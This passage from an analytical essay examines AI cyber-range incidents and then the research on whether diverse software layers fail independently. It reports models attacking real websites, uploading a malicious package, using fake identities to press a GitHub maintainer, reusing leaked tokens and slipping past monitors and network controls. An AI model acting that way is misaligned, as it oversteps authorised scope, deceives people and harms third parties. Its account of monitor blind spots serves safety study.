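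Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the fictional name matched a real domain. The company normally checks that a fictional name doesn't overlap with an existing company or website, but its check missed this little-known domain. Models from several of Irregular's customers then attacked it. OpenAI disclosed in August that one of its models had exploited a real website in this way, and Meta has also reported an incident involving Irregular.

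Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario. That explains the attacks on the matching domain, but the three incidents in Anthropic's July report each involved a different scenario. All three had the open connection in common, while a better choice of name would probably have prevented only one of them.

### How one belief weakened several protections

Many precautions look unnecessary in a sealed environment. The table lists six that failed or were missing in Irregular's tests.

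| Protection | Why it would matter less in a sealed environment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Checking network paths before a run | The configuration has already closed them | Nobody discovered the open connection |
| Monitoring runs as they happen | The agent can reach only fictional systems | Anthropic generally reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards |
| Limits in the prompt | There is nothing outside to exclude | The prompt put no limits on where to look for the flag |
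| Checking fictional names | The agent can't reach a real company with the same name | The check missed a real domain |
| Safeguards against hacking | An attack can't harm anyone | Anthropic tested the models without them |
| The model's own judgement | Anything within reach must be part of the exercise | The models attacked real systems |

The middle column is partly inferred, because neither company has explained every omission. But Anthropic acknowledges that a range with only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk, and that testing without safeguards is safe only if the containment works.

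In Rausand and Lundteigen's terms, the open connection was the root cause and the belief was the coupling factor. Transcript monitoring and the choice of a company name have nothing technical in common, so they look like independent protections.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the first report, states more bluntly that the company had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the environment, where it needed several. This is consistent with the table. When every other protection depends on a correct configuration, an error in it can make all of them fail, much as in the beta-factor model with β close to 100%.

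Reviewing a sample afterwards was a weak protection in any case, because bad runs were rare. Anthropic had six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. A random 1% sample of Anthropic's runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

Automated monitoring was difficult for a different reason. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the agent is supposed to make, and Irregular says that most existing monitors flag those too. The stray attacks usually came late, often after hundreds of turns. It would have been easier to flag any connection to an outside address, but someone would have had to see a reason to install a monitor for that in an environment that was supposed to have no outside connection.

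The evaluator was a shared dependency between competing companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta develop their models separately, but all three used Irregular's environments, which had the same fault. They therefore did not have three independent chances to notice it. OpenAI learned of its incident from Irregular on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular of its own. Time pressure may have contributed, since Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. One advantage of sharing an evaluator is that when one customer finds a fault, the evaluator can fix it for all of them.

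### Why the models did not stop

A model that recognised a target as real could have stopped, even if the network allowed it to continue. The three models in Anthropic's July report responded differently from one another to signs that a target was real.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real in all four runs but never stopped. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026. The research model, which was the newest, stopped on its own once it concluded its target was real.

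Anthropic said this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from around the point where the model had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so it may have stopped by luck in the original run.

A low rate like this could still end most attacks if each decision to continue were independent of the last. A 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions would become about 43% over 100 actions and 94% over 500. If the decisions are correlated, the model might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth, but one of its experiments with Mythos 5 suggests correlation. A reminder of the task's scope stopped that model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read before acting, but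 in only 40% when it came three turns earlier, apparently because the model's own recent activity outweighed it.

It is less clear how much the false statement in the prompt is to blame. In July, Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones, because it had told them they had no internet access. By September, it thought they had interpreted the evidence with a bias. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

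If the prompt alone had misled the models, better information should have corrected their judgement. The research model stopped in every replay after Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real. Better information had less effect on Mythos 5. At one point in its run, extra signs of a real network raised the share of replays in which it said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

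Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was in scope because it had the right name and the exercise network could reach it. That inference would have been sound in a sealed environment. The shared belief therefore explains part of the models' failure, but a cautious model would still have asked whether it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

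These experiments are limited because the replays began partway through runs in which the models had often already misbehaved, and because Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish which models misbehaved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active.

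Newer models do better in some tests. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The evidence on OpenAI's models conflicts. OpenAI had found in its own test that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target. But in September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others install) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

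A false belief can also spread to protections that evaluators add later. Anthropic tested several of its newer monitors on the three incidents from July. One kind reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor, though a separate system, accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic says that monitors designed to block actions as they happen catch this behaviour reliably, though it tested them on incidents it already knew about.

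### The UK institute's open connection

AISI had a comparable incident in July, but without any confusion over whether the internet was available. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

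Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread across 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI says that this was not an escape. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems, and none tried to break out. AISI had given the agents a connection for fetching tools, and an assumption about how they would use it proved wrong. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

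Some of the faults were in the instructions. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the task prompt, which led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the intended scope. According to a reader's summary of the technical report, posted as a comment on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, these runs paired the harder range with instructions for the easier one. The wrong prompt can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because they also did so in some runs where they had the information they needed.

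Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, concludes from the published prompt that the models found loopholes and did not break any rules. That is a fair reading of their internet use, which the prompt had no rule about, but it is less convincing for the fake identities, because a list of networks to attack hardly implies permission to deceive a stranger. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, does not make clear how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people. Willison was surprised that AISI ran the agents without any network sandboxing, and thought the attacks entirely unsurprising once AISI had also disabled the classifiers.

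The internet connection also linked runs that the virtual machines should have kept apart. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and reused. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had left in public. GitHub let agents share information, as the message board on OpenAI's package server did, but AISI did not control GitHub and needed its help to remove what the agents had left there.

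AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Because the monitor was not designed for this evaluation, it was slow to catch the activity, but it also did not share the evaluation's assumptions. It flagged unusual traffic regardless of what the agent believed or the prompt allowed. Similarly, the project maintainer had no reason to think the code was part of an exercise and judged it on its merits. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

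A carefully designed target can still be set up incorrectly for a test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI discloses in an accompanying blog post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that a setup error gave the models extra starting access. Such an error makes a success harder to interpret, even when the containment holds.

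### What different software could have prevented

Replacing the kernel, container or hypervisor would not have closed the open connection in Irregular's tests, because the models did not get online through a flaw in any of them. A second firewall from another vendor would have had the same gap if someone had configured it with the same misunderstanding. Using models from different companies didn't help either, since both Anthropic's and OpenAI's attacked the real domain.

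A second filter could have helped if a different team had set it up to block outside traffic by default, without relying on the first team's account of the environment. The two filters could have run the same software, because the software was not at fault. Trying to reach an outside address before each run would also have tested directly whether the environment was isolated.

Different software could have limited the damage once the models were online. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it reported in July. PyPI's security systems, which had no information about the test, removed Mythos 5's package, but only after 15 systems had installed it.

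In AISI's case, two different filters would have let the same actions through if both allowed general internet access. A narrower rule that let agents download tools but not create accounts or send messages would have blocked much of what happened. AISI is now building finer network controls into its ranges.

Misconfigurations may currently be more common than broken isolation. Anthropic searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had made use of various misconfigurations, none of which compromised systems outside the sandbox. But even a well-chosen rule depends on the software that enforces it. OpenAI's package server was a narrow opening, and agents got through it by exploiting flaws in the server's code. A second filter with different code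 might have helped, provided that its developers had not made the same mistakes.

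## Do independently written programs fail independently?

Since the 1970s, software engineers have studied how often separate developers make the same mistakes. They have mostly used N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. Their experiments show that separately written programs fail on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. Several versions together are still usually more reliable than one, but the improvement is smaller than it would be if their failures were independent.

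### The original idea

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a software equivalent of hardware redundancy. Hardware engineers can install three copies of a component and let two good ones outvote one that breaks. Copies of a program all have the same design faults, as in Ariane 5's guidance units. Chen and Avizienis therefore suggested that several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the programs would run on the same input, and a voter would pick the majority answer.

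Avizienis later described the idea behind this as a conjecture that if the teams work independently, leftover faults are unlikely to cause similar errors at the same point in two or more versions. Nobody can test the conjecture in that form because it doesn't specify a probability. Many reliability calculations relied on a stronger assumption, statistical independence, under which one version's failure on an input doesn't change the probability that another version will fail on it. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

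Figures like that led some advocates to expect savings. Avizienis suggested in 1984 that combining versions without extensive testing might cut costs and still increase reliability. Someone else proposed buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. When Knight and Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* in 1986, engineers were already using pairs of programs in systems where failures could kill. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their results differed.

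### The Knight–Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students each write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program decides whether radar echoes come from a threat that an anti-missile system should intercept. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 yes-or-no results. The problem came from an aerospace company, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities in it.

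The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each received 15 sample inputs with the correct results, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs, which they estimated equaled about 20 years of operation. They compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already run on several million test cases. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

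Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on just under 1%. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed.

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To test independence, Knight and Leveson calculated how many coincident failures chance alone would produce. If version i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

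P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

They calculated P₁, the probability that exactly one version fails, in a similar way. The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. If failures were independent, a million inputs would produce about 126 coincident failures, a tenth of the actual number. The difference is about 100 standard deviations (z = 100.51), and a z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

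About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved two or more versions. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain the overlap. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. This oversight made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of them among the 231.

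Knight and Leveson didn't think any of the shared faults came from the specification. One of their explanations was that some parts of a problem are harder than others for almost everyone. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most difficulty, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment in several papers. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

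The critics mainly objected that the experiment had not tested proper N-version programming. Avizienis said it used a "casual programming process" and believed that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that no data supported this. Their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis. They conceded that Kelly might have chosen difficult inputs on purpose. Both sides used students as programmers in their experiments.

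Avizienis and Lyu also said they had obtained different results at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages and identical faults were rare. But they had counted identical faults, not coincident failures, and Knight and Leveson found no sign of a test for independence. Counting identical faults misses those that look unrelated in the code but can still make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson had found many such faults in their own versions.

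The critics also argued that the Knight–Leveson specification left less room for diversity because it was only six pages long, while the UCLA one was 64. Knight and Leveson countered that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams fewer ways to differ. Their argument seems stronger, since Avizienis and his colleagues had themselves called part of their specification too detailed.

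Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed and a voter could have detected the disagreement. They replied that a system that gives no answer has still failed. That is right for an aircraft in flight, which can't simply stop, but a railway can turn its signals red and stop the trains. An evaluator can usually stop a test too, so a disagreement between two monitors is useful even when neither is right.

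The best evidence against the critics came from a second large experiment. A team led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included Kelly, collected 20 versions from four universities and ran them on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, its development method closely resembled the later one at UCLA. The team's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, again found that the versions did not fail independently. A single version failed on 0.6% of inputs on average and a majority of three versions failed on 0.02%, so voting still made failures about 30 times rarer.

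### Why separate work is not enough

Programs can fail together even when their programmers don't influence each other, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their argument needs only one assumption about the problem, that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. If two programmers work separately, their versions fail independently on any given input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The overall probability is the average of this over all the inputs that the programs will receive:

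P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The second step follows from the definition of variance. An engineer who assumes independence multiplies the two failure rates and gets (E[θ])². Variance is never negative, so that estimate is too low unless every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each version has a probability θ = 0.5 of failing on a hard input, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.005² = 0.0025% of inputs. In fact, both fail on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25%, 100 times as often. If one version fails, the input must be hard, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too. In the beta-factor model, this would mean a β of about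 50%, although the two programmers shared nothing but the problem.

As programs improve, the independent estimate is off by a larger factor. If testing made nine-tenths of the hard inputs easy, each version would fail on 0.05% of inputs and both would fail on 0.025%, which is now 1,000 times the independent estimate. The assumption of independence is therefore most misleading for highly reliable software, which is what evaluators want in an isolation layer.

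Adding versions can compensate, but it takes more of them than if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical group of programmers whose versions fail on one input in 5,000 on average, with no more than 10% of the versions failing on any one input. If the versions failed independently, five would bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17. If more than half of all programmers' versions would fail on an input, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on that input. Containment avoids this last problem because an agent has to get through every layer, not just a majority of them.

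The formula describes an average over all the programs that people might write, so two particular versions may have no failures in common. No one can measure θ for a new program without collecting many versions of it. For software that must be extremely reliable, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independence. The formula also assumes that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can look for the hard ones.

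### Making the versions differ on purpose

If two teams find the same inputs hard, keeping them apart doesn't change that. Giving them different methods might. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the Eckhardt–Lee model to versions developed by two methods, A and B, which could differ in programming language, tools or testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

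P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method also tend to be hard under the other. If they tend to be easy under the other, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

To see roughly how different the methods have to be, suppose again that each has trouble with 1% of inputs and fails on half of those, but that the two sets of hard inputs only partly overlap.

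| Hard inputs for A that are also hard for B | Both versions fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25% | 100 times as often |
| Half | 0.125% | 50 times as often |
| 10% | 0.025% | 10 times as often |
| 1% | 0.0025% | Equally often |
| None | Never | Less often |

A system whose teams are only kept separate stays in the top row. This is the argument for forced diversity, in which a project manager requires the teams to use different methods. But the methods must differ a great deal for the versions to fail independently. Even if 90% of the inputs that are hard for version A are easy for version B, the two fail together ten times as often as independent versions would.

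Nobody has shown that real projects can reach the bottom row. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the covariance was positive in data from the Knight–Leveson experiment. It was negative in another experiment, but they call that experiment rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Developers seldom know which inputs a method makes hard, so they can't easily choose a second method to complement it.

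Forced diversity helps more reliably when one working version is enough, as with layers of containment. If two methods produce equally reliable versions, using one of each is on average better than using the same method twice. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this doesn't always hold for a majority vote among three versions. It can also fail if the second method is much worse, so an evaluator who replaces a well-made second filter with a poor one just because its code is different may get more joint failures.

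Keeping teams separate also has disadvantages. Airbus used different software versions in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against them for the 777 because it believed separation would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access was a mistake of that kind, and less communication between them would not have made them more likely to discover it.

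### Versions written by AI

Cost was long a major obstacle to N-version programming, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce and that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. These versions may not differ in useful ways, because the models learn from overlapping text and code.

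In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents wrote their programs from the original specification, whereas the researchers' earlier system, Galápagos, had a language model rewrite an existing program into equivalent variants. Such variants can help against compiler bugs, but a mistake in the original program would remain in all of them. The new experiment covered 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

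The agents' programs were good too, and 27 of the 48 never failed. But they had 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Nearly all of these seem to come from one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions involve the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger, especially when the points are almost in a line. The published averages imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs.

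That cluster is close to a real case of the worked example. If θ is 18/48 on those 419 inputs and zero elsewhere, two versions fail together almost 2,400 times as often as independence would predict. The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal, so using different programming languages did not remove the problem. The choice of agent sometimes removed it. None of the 11 accepted versions from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so pairs that included one of them had no coincident failures.

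Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, where the specification did not say how to compare angles. The circle mistake looks more like the gaps in knowledge of geometry that Knight and Leveson found among their students.

Majority voting still helped. The table compares average failures per million inputs in the three large experiments. The last column gives the figure for three versions that fail independently, each at the average rate.

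| Experiment | One version | Majority of three | Majority of three if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 20 versions | 6,000 | 200 | 108 |
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 700 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Ron and colleagues, 48 AI versions | 387 | 131 | 0.45 |

Assuming independence was least accurate for the most reliable programs, as the Eckhardt–Lee formula suggests. In the NASA experiment, a majority of three versions failed together about twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The ratio was about 27 for the students' programs in the Knight–Leveson experiment and about 290 for the AI agents' programs. Three experiments are too few to establish a trend, and they did not all generate their inputs in the same way.

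Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17 for Knight and Leveson's students but only about three for the agents. Much of the agents' improvement came from outvoting one bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the agents' total. Without that program, the average version would have failed about 173 times, not far above the 131 for a majority vote of three.

In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then compared the number of failures each remaining pair shared with the number expected by chance. For example, two programs that each fail 5 of 20 tests should share 5 × 5 ÷ 20 = 1.25 failures by chance. On average, 66% of pairs shared significantly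 more failures than chance would predict. For edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the figure was 72%. Security flaws often lie in the handling of unusual inputs, so the higher figure is probably more relevant to containment.

Majority voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement. Mixing programming languages helped less than mixing models, and changing the prompt hardly helped, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, switching models changes which inputs are hard more than switching languages or prompts does.

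The most complementary pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible improvement with five programs. But no mixture was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of its problems alone, while the most reliable pair solved 97%. For anyone with a limited budget, one program from the strongest model may therefore be a better choice than a vote that includes programs from weaker models.

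The twelve models were mostly small or old by late 2026, and the stronger ones had more distinctive failures, so newer models from different companies may share fewer mistakes. But programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together, particularly on edge cases. The comparison with chance also treats all tests of one type as equally difficult, so it can't show whether programs failed together because the models have similar tendencies or because some tests would be hard for any programmer. Using a different model can help with shared tendencies, but not with tests that are hard for everyone.

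Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same underlying mistake of relying on totals, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Two AI-written filters could likewise fail on different tests because of a shared misunderstanding, and an evaluator who looked only at the test results would mistake them for independent layers.

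## Does diversity help against an attacker who searches for flaws?

Diversity makes attacks harder, but the failure rates in the N-version experiments are a poor guide to how much harder, because those experiments used random inputs, which seldom trigger a flaw. For example, about one random input in 2,400 would trigger the most widely shared mistake in the AI agents' programs, but an attacker who knows about the mistake can trigger it every time. The effort an attacker needs to find a usable flaw in each layer matters more for security, as does whether the same flaw also works on the next layer.

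The experiments also counted a joint failure only when two versions failed on the same input. An attacker can use one flaw to get through the first layer of containment and another, hours later, to get through the second, and so can breach two layers that would never fail together by chance. Trail of Bits' agent combined several flaws in this way.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability is useful for reasoning about deliberate attacks, although some security specialists have concluded otherwise. An attacker may know what they are doing, but the defender doesn't know when the next new attack will come or what it will exploit, so the defender still has to reason about chances. Littlewood and Strigini accept that security differs from reliability in some ways. Attackers may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until someone fixes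 it, and they control which kinds of attack a system faces.

That control affects how to choose a pair of defences. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which they illustrate with intrusion detectors, has the same form as the Littlewood–Miller one, with attacks in place of inputs. Suppose there are two equally common types of attack and three monitors to choose from, and that the monitors miss attacks independently within each type. The miss rates in the table are invented.

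| Monitor | Type 1 attacks missed | Type 2 attacks missed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| A and B together | 1% | 12% | 6.5% |
| A and C together | 5% | 3% | 4% |

Monitors A and B are the best two on average, but A and C make the better pair. The difference is larger against an attacker who knows the monitors' weaknesses. Such an attacker would use type 2 against A and B and succeed 12% of the time, but their best choice against A and C succeeds only 5% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini call this approach tailored diversity, in which each layer is strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. Tailoring requires test results for each type of attack, and they complain that published tests often give only averages. The results may also not carry over to a new attacker. In *How Diverse Are Layered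 Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested safeguards around language models and concluded that measured diversity applies only to one combination of layers, attacker and target.

### Layers behind one another and systems side by side

Using different software can protect an evaluator or expose it, depending on whether an agent has to break through all of it or only one part. If an agent has to get through a container and then a hypervisor, it needs a flaw in both. If an evaluator runs half its agents in gVisor and half in Firecracker, a flaw in either is enough for one of them to escape.

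Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one product in the time available, and success with one product doesn't affect the chance with another.

| Arrangement | What the attacker needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical layers, one behind the other | One flaw, used twice | 10% |
| Two different layers, one behind the other | A flaw in each | 1% |
| Two identical systems side by side | One flaw | 10% |
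| Two different systems side by side | A flaw in either | 19% |

Diversity makes a break-in ten times rarer in the first arrangement and nearly twice as likely in the second. It can still limit the damage when systems are side by side, because a flaw in gVisor would not release the agents in Firecracker. But where a single escape is serious, an evaluator should prefer the stronger product for every agent, or put one behind the other. (Reliability engineers call any arrangement in which one failure is enough a "series system", even if its parts stand side by side, so the word "series" can mislead here.)

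A service that bypasses the layers, as Artifactory did for OpenAI's agents, turns the first arrangement into the second. The two different layers have a 1% chance of failing together. If the agent can also reach a package server with its own internet connection, and the attacker has a 10% chance of finding a flaw in that server, the total chance of getting out rises to 10.9%. Adding a third layer with different software would reduce it only to 10.1%, while removing the server would bring it back to 1%.

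Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which the benefit of redundancy depends on the attack. The internet's address system relied on 13 groups of root servers, any one of which could in principle do the job. Fires and hardware faults at different sites would be almost independent. An attacker who had to guess a separate password for each server would need 13 times the effort, but one who found a back door in software common to all of them would need hardly any extra. If an attacker could use one compromised server to corrupt the rest, having 13 would be a disadvantage, because the attacker could pick the weakest.

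### How many flaws do operating systems share?

The benefit of different layers depends on how often one flaw affects both. Two studies counted such shared flaws in operating systems, using the US government's National Vulnerability Database. *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,887 flaws reported between 1994 and September 2010. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) extended the data to the end of 2011, for a total of 2,270. Both covered the same 11 systems: three from the BSD family, two versions of Solaris, three Linux distributions and three versions of Windows.

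The researchers read every description and sorted the flaws into drivers, kernel, system software and applications. They counted shared flaws for three kinds of server. The first had all the software that came with the system, the second had no unnecessary applications, and the third was like the second but could be attacked only over the network. The table shows some of the later study's 55 pairs.

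| Pair | All shared flaws | Without applications | Without applications, network attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 282 | 125 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 66 | 28 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 49 | 33 |
| Solaris and Red Hat | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Systems from the same family shared far more flaws than systems from different families. In the 2011 study, counting only flaws open to network attack on servers without applications cut the number of shared flaws by 56% on average and left more than half of the pairs with at most one. In the later study's table, the same restrictions raise the number of pairs with no shared flaws from 9 to 18 (11 to 21 in its text). Only seven of these remotely usable flaws affected four or more systems.

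In 2011, Garcia and colleagues tested whether past data on flaws could help someone choose systems for the future. They considered a group of four servers that vote on each answer and can tolerate a break-in at one of them. Using data up to 2005, they chose the most diverse set, which was Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. From 2006 to 2010, only one remotely exploitable flaw affected two members of that set. Four copies of Debian, the best single system on the earlier data, would have shared nine such flaws.

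These results support choosing systems from different families, but they are weaker evidence about how many flaws two systems share. A database entry doesn't show whether anyone checked every system, or whether an attacker could use the flaw in practice. The lists of affected systems are uncertain. For example, a flaw in the design of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, affected nine systems according to the 2011 study and six according to the later one. Red Hat, which wasn't among the six, had said that some of its releases were affected.

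Shared kernels are a more serious problem for anyone building containment from Linux. Garcia and colleagues counted only flaws that the database listed under an operating system's name, and they warn that their counts are too low if many flaws were listed under a shared component, such as a kernel. They were surprised that Linux distributions shared so few flaws and attributed this to the changes each distribution makes to its kernel and system software. Missing kernel entries could be another reason, so these numbers don't justify treating Debian and Ubuntu as two independent layers.

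The lowest counts also leave out flaws that require local access, which matter in many evaluations because an agent in a container can already run commands on the machine. Including them raises the number of flaws shared by Debian and Red Hat from 13 to 28. The network-only count is more relevant if the agent has to attack a separate machine.

Finally, researchers can count only the flaws someone has reported. In 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security and a member of Garcia and colleagues' most diverse set. The flaw existed during most of the years the two studies covered, but neither could include it. Old flaws also weaken the case for using different releases of one system. The later study found no shared flaws in 85% of pairs of Debian and Red Hat releases, but many of the flaws Mythos Preview found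 were ten or twenty years old, so several releases may contain them.

### Variants that one input cannot compromise

Using different products leaves it to chance how many flaws they share. *N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) proposed deliberately making copies of a program differ so that certain attacks could not work on all of them.

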